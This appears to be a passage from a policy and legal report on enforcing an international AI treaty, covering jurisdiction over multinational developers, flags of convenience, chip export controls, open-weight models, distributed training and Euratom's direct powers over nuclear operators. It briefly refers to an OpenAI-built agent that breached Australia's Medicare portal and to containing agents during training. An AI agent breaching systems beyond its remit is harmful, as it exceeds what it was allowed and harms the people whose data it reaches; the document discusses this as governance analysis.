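Government ownership of AI laboratories would remove much of the legal difficulty of inspecting them in the United States. The Cato Institute's *Constitutional Problems Enforcing Biological Weapons Convention* says that "few constitutional difficulties exist" when inspectors visit missile sites that the government owns. The government wouldn't need a warrant to let inspectors into its own laboratory, and it wouldn't owe compensation if its own secrets leaked. But university researchers would still have free speech rights, and inspectors would still need warrants to look for chips in private buildings.

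Moving AI development into state laboratories would also change the politics. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will gain political power and use it against limits on development, since their leaders believe in advanced AI and stand to profit from it. A state laboratory would have no shareholders, though its generals might resist limits just as strongly. The pay gap between inspectors and AI engineers might shrink if governments put the engineers on government salaries, but they could instead match what the companies pay now.

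Whoever owned a model, inspectors would still have to account for computing, find undeclared chips and judge what the model can do. A government would guard its model weights at least as closely as a company does. *The Closing Window* warns that major powers may refuse intrusive inspections, especially at sensitive data centres and state-run AI programmes. The START treaties offer some precedent for accepting such inspections, since Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into military sites.

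Private ownership may make it easier to catch a government cheating. Scher notes that companies often announce where their large data centres are, and Epoch AI used permits, company documents and other public sources to find them. A government could classify the same information if it ran the data centres. Its employees would probably also risk prison for telling an inspector about a secret project. Nationalising the laboratories would give each government more control over its own AI, but it could leave other countries knowing less about what that government was doing.

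## Companies that work across several countries

An AI company may have its headquarters, data centres, suppliers and customers in different countries, some of which may not join an AI treaty. A company that disliked the treaty's limits could move its work to a country that hasn't joined. Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the country where it is located lets them in.

### Territory, nationality and effects

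Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules, and its strongest basis is territory. A state can regulate what happens inside its borders no matter who owns the business, so Japan can regulate an American company's data centre in Osaka.

A state can regulate what companies with its nationality do abroad. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered, even if all its owners live elsewhere. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim on behalf of the Belgian shareholders of a company registered in Canada. A subsidiary also takes its nationality from where it is registered, so its nationality may differ from its parent's.

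A state can also regulate some foreign conduct because of the effects that conduct has at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to a cartel that foreign aluminium makers had formed abroad, because the cartel was meant to affect American imports and did. Other governments often resent such rulings, and Britain passed a law in 1980 to help its companies resist them.

A state may make rules about conduct abroad that it cannot enforce there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. Australia could make it a crime for a developer to let an AI agent into an Australian server, but Australian police could not search the developer's San Francisco office without US permission.

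### One model in five countries

Suppose an AI company registers in state A and trains a model at a subsidiary's data centre in state B. A factory in state C made the chips, and most of the customers live in state D. The company then publishes the model's weights, and someone in state E downloads a copy. States A to D have joined an AI treaty, but E has not.

| Step | Who can regulate it | Where powers overlap or run out |
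|---|---|---|
| The parent company plans the model in A | A, by territory and nationality | B can refuse to host the training, but can't give orders inside A |
| The subsidiary trains the model in B | B, by territory and nationality; A, through its power over the parent | A and B can give conflicting orders |
| A factory makes the chips in C | C, by territory | C can attach conditions to the sale, but needs B's consent to check them |
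| Customers use the model in D | D, by territory and effects; A, by the parent's nationality | D can block the service, but may need A's help to collect a fine |
| The company publishes the weights | A and B, before publication | Either can punish the company afterwards, but neither can recall the copies |
| Someone runs a copy in E | E, by territory | E has no treaty duties, and the others can regulate only their own citizens and companies there |
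| The copy harms people in D | E, by territory; D, by effects | D can bring charges, but can't make an arrest in E |

At the training stage the company has too many regulators, and their orders can conflict. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan barred the foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway. The company obeyed France, the US government punished it, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. An AI treaty could prevent such conflicts by specifying which state's order takes precedence.

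The United States also claims power over some goods that foreign companies make abroad. In May 2020 it extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made with American tools or software for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TSMC stopped accepting orders from Huawei. This claim doesn't fit neatly under territory, nationality or effects, but it worked because TSMC couldn't run its factories without American equipment.

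State E is the main gap, because if it doesn't want to regulate the person with the copy, no treaty member has the legal power to do so instead.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have exploited this sort of gap for a century. A ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and on the high seas that country normally has sole power over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag but doesn't define one. Some countries therefore offer what critics call flags of convenience, registering ships for foreign owners who want low taxes and light rules. In 1922 two American passenger liners switched to Panama's flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity.

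The most effective response came from the countries where ships call. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker owned by an American oil company, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. A ship in port is on the port state's territory, so inspectors don't need permission from the country where it is registered. They can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it and ban repeat offenders. They make roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detain the ship in about one in 25.

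The Paris authorities also grade each flag by how often they detain its ships. Ships from flags with bad records face more inspections, so a registry has a commercial reason to police its fleet. Liberia has long been on the list of best-performing flags, which suggests that an open registry can be careful. Under the main safety and pollution treaties, ports must give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than ships from parties, so an owner who wants to unload in Rotterdam gains little by registering in a country that hasn't joined.

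States could use access to their markets to regulate AI companies, as they use access to their ports to regulate ships. The EU's AI Act already covers developers anywhere in the world if they put a model on the EU market. But port inspectors can board only the ships that come to port. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil while avoiding European ports, some flying the flags of countries that never registered them. Similarly, a company that trained a dangerous model in state E for E's army would have no reason to enter the EU market.

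### The Metals Company

Shipping companies usually moved to small states. A seabed mining company has instead turned to the United States, which is not a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and is powerful enough to ignore complaints.

Under the convention, the International Seabed Authority regulates mining beyond national waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, works with the Authority through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. In their 2011 opinion on seabed sponsors, judges worried about companies seeking out lenient states, but they did not discuss the possibility that a company might leave the system altogether.

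The International Seabed Authority has been writing rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. RNZ's *International Seabed Authority launches inquiry into deep sea mining firm* (2025) reports that The Metals Company had planned to apply in June 2025 for permission to mine, even if the rules were unfinished. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the deep sea under American law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) reports that the company soon announced it would go through its US subsidiary.

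The subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues permits under a 1980 statute. Its applications cover many of the same areas as the group's contracts with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The United States holds that a state outside the convention keeps the old freedom to mine the high seas. Most parties to the convention reply that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind and that no country may license mining there on its own.

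In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries were still honouring their contracts. The subsidiaries sued the Authority in June 2026 and asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber to halt the inquiry. On 18 July the judges told the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions to the Nauru subsidiary, but did not suspend the inquiry (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026).

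Two days later the Authority's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract. Mongabay reports that the subsidiary had met all the criteria for renewal and will keep its exclusive exploration rights for another five years. The Metals Company therefore still holds a claim under the treaty while it asks a non-party for permission to mine.

The American application has advanced since then. In August, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) announced that a combined application for an exploration licence and a commercial permit met the agency's information requirements. On 30 September, two conservation groups sued over an exploration application that NOAA had certified. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) said that the agency had withheld the relevant documents from the public.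 Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company said on 9 November that it expected NOAA's decision on the combined application by mid-December. The company's shares rose 13% that morning.

Other companies have followed. By October 2026 the areas claimed under American law were comparable in size to those licensed by the Authority, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

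The convention's members still have some options. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says they discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention. They can also use their power over the company's partners. Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch firm, has agreed to operate the mining machinery, and both Switzerland and the Netherlands belong to the convention. The Northern Miner's *Allseas ocean bottom mining contract violates UN law, Greenpeace-backed prof says* (2026) describes a professor's argument that Allseas has already broken the law of the sea. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned the analysis, so it presents one side's case. If a court agreed with it, the two governments could come under pressure to stop Allseas. If they did, The Metals Company would need another contractor.

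The Metals Company could switch regulators easily because it already had an American subsidiary and the minerals stayed where they were. A frontier AI company would find it much harder to move to a small country outside an AI treaty, because it would need chips, electricity and engineers there. But if the United States stayed outside the treaty, most leading developers would be beyond its reach without having to move.

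### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose grading countries somewhat as the Paris authorities grade flags. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for AI and check each country's laws and enforcement, while governments would regulate their own companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

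Similar checks exist in other fields. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) points to the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, and to the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. These bodies monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them.

American aviation law shows how a country's safety rating can put pressure on its companies. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a foreign regulator falls short of the UN aviation agency's standards, airlines from that country can't add flights to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and got it back in September 2023. In the meantime, Mexican airlines had a strong reason to want their government to fix its regulator, even if their own aircraft were safe.

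Certification would work best on small and medium-sized countries that need access to larger markets. Few governments would ban American or Chinese goods because an inspector had found fault with either country's AI law, so the organisation would be under great pressure to certify both countries. The import ban would also require customs officers to know which goods involved AI, a problem that had already arisen under one of the most successful environmental treaties.

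### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol feared that factories making ozone-damaging chemicals would move to countries that hadn't joined. They therefore required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in 1993. Parties later restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could be exempted from these bans if it showed that it was following the treaty's rules.

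Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. The protocol's trade rules made staying out expensive, but they weren't the only reason countries joined. A fund also helped developing countries pay for the change, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

The protocol also required its parties to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. In 1993 the parties decided that this wasn't feasible. Trager's import ban has the same weakness, because a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks exactly like one designed without it.

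Cheating on the Montreal Protocol left evidence in the air, but copying an AI model does not. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

### Denying chips to non-parties

Chips are easier to stop at a border than AI-designed goods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries without a certificate. A country that later met the standard could start buying again.

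The agreement would need only a few active members, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive items nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A registry of chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. It would not cover ordinary electronics, since only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to matter.

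Belfield worries about "compute havens", the AI equivalent of tax havens, where companies could train models without oversight. He proposes preventing these havens from buying the chips they would need. Stockpiling chips would not help a haven for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

Belfield lists several weaknesses in his proposal. Chip controls encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and research into training methods that need fewer chips. Countries that buy many chips but lack strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent a system that others designed. He also thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. That would make it easier to set up but leave out the country with the second-largest share of the world's AI computing.

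The MIRI draft treaty starts with both the United States and China. Its members would track new chips and control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues propose that members first offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, and finally act to "disrupt" a project to build superintelligence.

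The legal basis weakens at each step. Governments have wide freedom to decide who may buy their chips. But bombing a data centre in a state that has not joined the treaty would be much harder to justify. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

### Models that anyone can download

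All these proposals rely on something that has to cross a border, and model weights can cross one in an ordinary download. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it calls the largest open-weight model yet. According to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE, independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

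Denying chips to state E would do little to stop people there from running this model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes one byte of memory, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 billion bytes, then holding the model takes:

2.8 × 10¹² ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 35 chips

At the price in the MIRI draft, 35 chips cost about $1.1 million. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the number of chips to about 18. Serving millions of customers would take far more, but a small group with a harmful purpose wouldn't need to do that.

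American companies illustrate a different problem with certification and import bans. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported on 20 November that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

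Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Officials enforcing a trade ban by checking imports, invoices or contracts would have found nothing. Developers also modify the models after obtaining them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

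The United States has jurisdiction over Airbnb and DoorDash, American companies that use Chinese open-weight models in the country, and it could order them to stop. But when a model's weights are open, a government has to regulate thousands of users instead of one developer, and it has to find them first. The two committee chairs, both Republicans, are worried about dependence on China rather than about treaties, but they face the same difficulty. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as it did with Huawei's network equipment. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months.

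The Montreal Protocol had an advantage here too. A factory that cleans its products with a banned solvent needs fresh supplies, so a trade ban affects it more each month. A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, although it falls behind newer ones. That somewhat reduces the danger if the danger comes from being at the frontier, but not if the model can already help someone make a weapon.

A treaty would therefore have to apply before publication, while states A and B still have power over the company. Export law has tended not to restrict published material. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. According to AKE, people in Washington are again debating, because of Kimi K3, whether the government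 should restrict open weights as it restricts chips. The United States could stop Meta from publishing a model this way, but it would need China to stop Moonshot.

### Does frontier training still need large sites?

Supporters of chip controls can reply that someone has to train a model before anyone can download it, and that frontier training takes enormous sites. Belfield expects that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. If so, regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies.

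Recent construction supports the point about size, though Finke reports that the quickest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is only 12 months. A non-party would find it hard to hide a year of building work on that scale, and it would also need a supplier willing to sell it the chips.

Developers can also spread training across several sites, but published attempts have been much smaller. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. It had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard estimate of the computing is six operations for each parameter and token:

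6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than 300 times as many as INTELLECT-1. Although INTELLECT-1 was far from the frontier, its training used six times the compute at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Each machine held only eight chips, half the draft's limit for an undeclared site, so inspectors looking for large buildings would have missed it.

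The size of the site also matters less for matching abilities that earlier models already have. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would take about 8 × 10²² operations after five years, not much more than Prime Intellect used. Belfield accepts that better algorithms or advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling.

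A treaty that relies on large sites can therefore control frontier AI only for a time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. It would catch up sooner if American or Chinese companies had published their best weights before stopping, because it could start from those.

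## Obligations placed directly on companies by international law

A British company that makes ink from thiodiglycol must admit chemical weapons inspectors because Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires it to. If Parliament repealed the act, Britain would be breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the company could lawfully turn the inspectors away. A **direct obligation** binds the company under international law itself, so a government can't remove it by changing national law.

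Placing international legal obligations directly on AI companies is attractive because national laws on frontier AI differ so much and governments can repeal them. But the success of this approach depends on whether international law can bind a company at all, and on who would enforce the obligations.

### Can a company have international duties?

Lawyers usually start with a case about the United Nations. In September 1948, gunmen from the militant group Lehi killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from the responsible state, as a government could for its own officials.

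In its 1949 *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the UN could have international rights and duties because its members had given it tasks that it couldn't carry out otherwise. The Court added that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community.

The case for a company having duties under international law is weaker than the case for the UN, because states created the UN by treaty, while a company exists because one country registered it. But if the needs of the international community determine who can have such duties, states could agree that they need companies to have some.

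Supporters of corporate duties point out that companies already have rights under international law. Many investment treaties let a foreign company sue a government before an international tribunal, without help from its home country. Individuals already have duties under international law, and people have gone to prison for breaking them. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers continue a lawsuit against Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, over alleged forced labour. The majority thought it at least arguable that customary international law binds companies. Nevsun settled before any court decided whether it does.

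Opponents reply that states wrote those investment rights into treaties and have mostly chosen not to add matching duties. They also cite the Nuremberg judges, who said that people, not "abstract entities", commit international crimes, although the judges were answering an argument about states. In 1998 France proposed letting the new International Criminal Court try companies. Other governments did not agree, partly because some countries' laws did not allow criminal charges against companies.

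Those who argue that international law does not bind companies directly are right about most existing law. But their argument is based on what states have done so far, so it would not apply to a treaty clause that clearly imposed a duty on companies.

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights for years. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Binding treaty* traces the talks to a resolution that Ecuador and South Africa drafted in 2014. The UN Human Rights Council adopted it by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted for the resolution, and the United States and the EU's members on the council voted against it. The working group negotiating the treaty has produced five drafts, the latest in 2023.

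More than 70 states took part in the eleventh round in October 2025 and negotiated Articles 12 to 24, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights*. South Centre's *The UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026) says this round completed most of the technical preparation and moved the talks into their final, political phase. That may be optimistic, because delegates were still consulting on the preamble and Article 1 in May 2026, according to ESCR-Net's *Defending the Original Mandate of the UN Binding Treaty* (2026).

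The twelfth round of UN negotiations on business and human rights began on 12 October 2026. Südwind's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), a statement by an Austrian human rights group, urged Austria, which had voted against starting the talks, to take an active part.

Even if governments finish this treaty, it may place few obligations directly on companies. The 2023 draft mainly requires states to regulate companies, prevent abuses and give victims access to courts. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would reach companies through national law.

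### Nuclear companies under Euratom

The strongest precedent is the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six countries founded in 1957 and which now has the same members as the EU. Chapter VII of its treaty (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) places duties on "anyone" who sets up or operates a nuclear plant. It also requires the European Commission to check that nuclear material isn't diverted from the uses its users have declared.

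The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). A company planning a large new plant must send the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options, so that inspectors can plan for safeguards before construction starts. Once the plant is running, the company must account for its nuclear material and report changes to the Commission.

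A Euratom operator deals directly with the European Commission and tells its national government what it has sent to the Commission. In Japan, by contrast, an operator's reports reach the IAEA through the Foreign Ministry.

The Commission must consult a country before an inspector's first visit there, but not before that inspector's later visits. Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The government may send officials along, but these officials must not delay the visit.

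If a company refuses to let inspectors in, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get access.

The Commission can also punish the company by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or taking away some or all of its nuclear material. This last sanction has an unusual legal basis, because Euratom owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use, and companies only have a right to use it. Chapter VII does not provide for fines.

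### The ANF Lingen case

In 1990 the European Commission put administrators into Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH (ANF Lingen), a privately owned company with about 200 employees that made reactor fuel in north-western Germany. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes what went wrong.

On 8 May, workers left a pallet holding three boxes of enriched uranium outside, near a storage area for empty containers. Three days later, another employee was preparing 72 empty containers for shipment to the parent company in Richland, Washington. He noticed radioactivity labels, assumed that someone had forgotten to remove them, and replaced them with labels saying "empty". An ordinary lorry took the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle.

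Staff in Richland found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. ANF Lingen had not noticed that it was missing. The company told the Commission the next day.

The boxes held about 147 kilograms of uranium products, but the uranium was far from weapons grade. In effective kilograms, the unit used in safeguards, uranium like this counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. Even if all the weight is counted as uranium, the shipment comes to:

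49.84 × 0.027² + 97.15 × 0.0395² ≈ 0.19 effective kilograms

Companies normally had to announce an export in advance only if it exceeded one effective kilogram, but ANF Lingen's own safeguards rules required notice of smaller exports too.

The Commission called the breach serious and blamed repeated negligence and a lack of back-up checks, though it accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. It placed ANF Lingen under administration for four months. The administrators were responsible only for safeguards, but for that purpose they could see any document, enter any office and give any instruction to managers or staff. Germany had to agree to the choice of administrators, and did so in a letter of 15 August, according to a second decision by the European Commission (1990).

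ANF Lingen appealed on 6 October. Under the Euratom treaty, an appeal suspends the sanction unless the European Court of Justice orders otherwise. The Commission asked for immediate enforcement in November, and the Court granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators were due to leave (*Order of the Court*, 1990). The company had not objected to the administrators finishing their work, but a company that did object could have blocked them for two of the four months.

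The Court rejected the appeal itself on 21 January 1993, in case C-308/90. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of the arguments, ANF Lingen said that an accidental export was not a serious violation. The Court answered that these rules were fundamental to Euratom's work, so any breach was serious. The company also said that the breach was over and that it had already improved its procedures. The Court held that the Commission could still impose a sanction, and that nobody had shown the improvements would have satisfied the Commission.

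Finally, ANF Lingen argued that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors. The Court replied that inspectors could check the accounts, but administrators could overrule the managers and so prevent a repeat.

The Commission treated later cases more leniently. In 1997 Enusa, a Spanish fuel company, made almost the same mistake and sent about 80 kilograms of uranium to the United States in containers that staff thought were empty. During an earlier stock check, an employee had found six drums missing, deleted them from the inventory and told nobody. Even so, the Commission issued only a warning, giving weight to the company's good record and to internal procedures that would have prevented the error if staff had followed them (*Commission Decision of 12 December 1997*). ANF Lingen also had a good record, with more than 350 deliveries since 1979 and no similar mistake.

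In three other cases, the Commission issued only warnings. *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* concerned poor uranium accounting at Dounreay, a British government site in Scotland. In 2006 the Commission warned the operator of Sellafield, in England, over its accounts, though according to the extract published by EU Monitor, it did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* warned a Portuguese research centre that had no reliable accounting system. The Commission still uses its Euratom power over operators, but has been cautious with it.

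### Why Euratom could do this

Euratom's founders created institutions that could make binding decisions, and a court to review them. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a case about the related treaty on the common market, the Court of Justice held that the member states had limited their sovereign rights and created a legal order that applied to individuals as well as governments. National courts gradually accepted most of this, and national police and officials carry out the institutions' decisions. Lawyers call such a system **supranational** because its institutions have authority over the member states in the areas they control.

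Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, contrasts the European Commission's nuclear powers with those of the IAEA, a classic international organisation that lacks such powers. Kilb compares them only with the Commission's powers over competition, where it can investigate and fine companies directly. He credits the nuclear powers for Euratom having detected no major diversion since 1958. Kilb worked for Euratom, and the absence of detected cases doesn't show what would have happened under ordinary IAEA safeguards.

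Chapter VII of the Euratom treaty exempts material for defence needs once a company is processing it specially for that purpose. In a case about Britain's Jason reactor, summarised by InforMEA, the Court of Justice held that military activities fall outside the treaty altogether. A similar exemption would leave a large gap in an AI treaty, because a company may sell much the same model to an army and to the public.

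Euratom has also been hard to update. According to Wolf's *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*, governments have never changed the treaty in substance because they disagree so strongly about nuclear power. The Commission can update the detailed safeguards rules with the Council's approval, but it did not replace the 1976 regulation until 2005, or the 2005 regulation until 2025. An AI authority would have to update its rules much faster.

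### Seabed contracts and liability treaties

The seabed regime binds companies through contracts, which they sign with the International Seabed Authority to explore the deep seabed. A company has to report every year, admit the Authority's inspectors to its ships and obey emergency orders. The Authority can suspend or end the contract if the company commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, and can fine it for lesser breaches. The Authority must usually give the company a chance to go to court before doing either.

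The company accepts these duties because it gets exclusive rights to an area of seabed in return. An AI authority would need something equally valuable to offer, such as access to advanced chips. The Metals Company held exploration contracts but still sought an American mining permit, which shows the weakness of this approach. Its subsidiaries' case against the Authority shows that a contract gives a company legal rights as well as duties.

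Nuclear liability treaties, mainly the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make companies pay for accidents. If a supplier's faulty pump causes an accident at a reactor, victims claim against the reactor's operator instead of the supplier, which lawyers call **channelling** liability. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was negligent. The operator must carry insurance or another financial guarantee, and claims normally go to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened.

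This system spares victims a long argument about whom to sue, and it protects suppliers, who might otherwise refuse to sell parts. But the treaties allow countries to cap what an operator pays, and they don't bind countries that haven't joined. The Soviet Union had joined neither treaty when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it did not compensate victims abroad.

Channelling liability would be simple for a case like the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because OpenAI built and ran the agent. It would be harder for Airbnb's customer service, which uses Airbnb's own customised versions of Alibaba's models. A treaty that made Alibaba pay would hold it responsible for changes it didn't make and couldn't see. If Airbnb had to pay instead, Alibaba would have less reason to make its models safe before publishing them.

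### The case for binding AI companies directly

In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argue that technology companies need a place in international agreements on AI. Bremmer runs the consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was leading another AI company, Inflection, when the essay appeared, so he was proposing a role for companies like his own.

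Bremmer and Suleyman argue that AI companies have become powerful actors in their own right because they control systems that governments can neither build nor fully understand. They conclude that rules written by governments alone would fail, so companies should help make them. They also argue that governments should keep the final say and guard against companies shaping the rules in their own interest.

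A treaty can impose duties on a company that had no place in the negotiations. ANF Lingen never signed the Euratom treaty and had no vote in its institutions, but the Commission could still send administrators into its offices. States could likewise bind OpenAI or Anthropic directly without giving either company a place in the negotiations.

Companies have only partly outgrown governments. The US commerce secretary made Anthropic shut off two of its models in June 2026 with a single letter. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes how China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 cut their share value by trillions of dollars and split Alibaba into six parts. Both governments could force their companies to obey a treaty if they wanted to.

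The claim about knowledge is stronger. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told Australia. If a treaty had given an AI authority the powers over OpenAI that the Commission has over nuclear companies, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to it promptly, and inspectors could have asked for the agent's logs. If OpenAI had refused, a judge would have ruled within three days.

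The authority could then have put administrators in charge of how OpenAI contains its agents during training. OpenAI added its own monitoring after the breach, but ANF Lingen had also improved its procedures, and the Court of Justice still upheld the sanction against it.

A national law could impose almost all of the same obligations. A direct obligation under a treaty would matter most if a government never passed that law, repealed it or quietly exempted a company it favoured. President Trump was able to revoke President Biden's reporting rule for large training runs, but if OpenAI had owed that duty directly under a treaty, he could have ended it only by withdrawing the United States from the treaty or persuading the other members to change it.

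A government that won't enforce its own law against a company will probably not enforce an international one either. A direct obligation would still give the treaty's other members a legal basis for acting against the company. If the treaty allowed it, courts in France or Japan, for example, could order OpenAI's local subsidiaries to pay a penalty. That would put pressure on a company with customers in many countries, but much less on one that worked only for its own government.

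### Would companies gain too much influence?

Critics worry that a company with its own place in a treaty would look more like a government and have more influence over the rules. A regulator that depended on the company's experts might struggle to resist that influence. Existing UN texts keep companies at a distance. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, which only "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws".

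The International Labour Organization (ILO) has given private groups a formal role in writing treaties since 1919. Each member country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate has a vote, and a new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Only states can then ratify the convention and become parties to it.

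The ILO's employer delegates represent thousands of businesses with different interests, though, and workers' delegates balance them. Frontier AI has only about five leading developers, so a joint delegate chosen by them would speak for nearly the whole industry. States could reduce this danger by letting companies give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote. Chemical companies advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in much this way.

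Companies kept out of the talks would still influence them by lobbying their own governments. The drug industry had no vote on the biological weapons protocol, but the US government shared the industry's objections to routine visits. Formal hearings would at least let other governments see what the companies were asking for.

### Enforcement and the great powers

Even Euratom relies on its member states to enforce its rules. The treaty requires national authorities to ensure that inspectors can enter a plant and that sanctions are enforced. The Commission has no police, and it needed Germany's agreement to appoint anyone to run ANF Lingen's safeguards.

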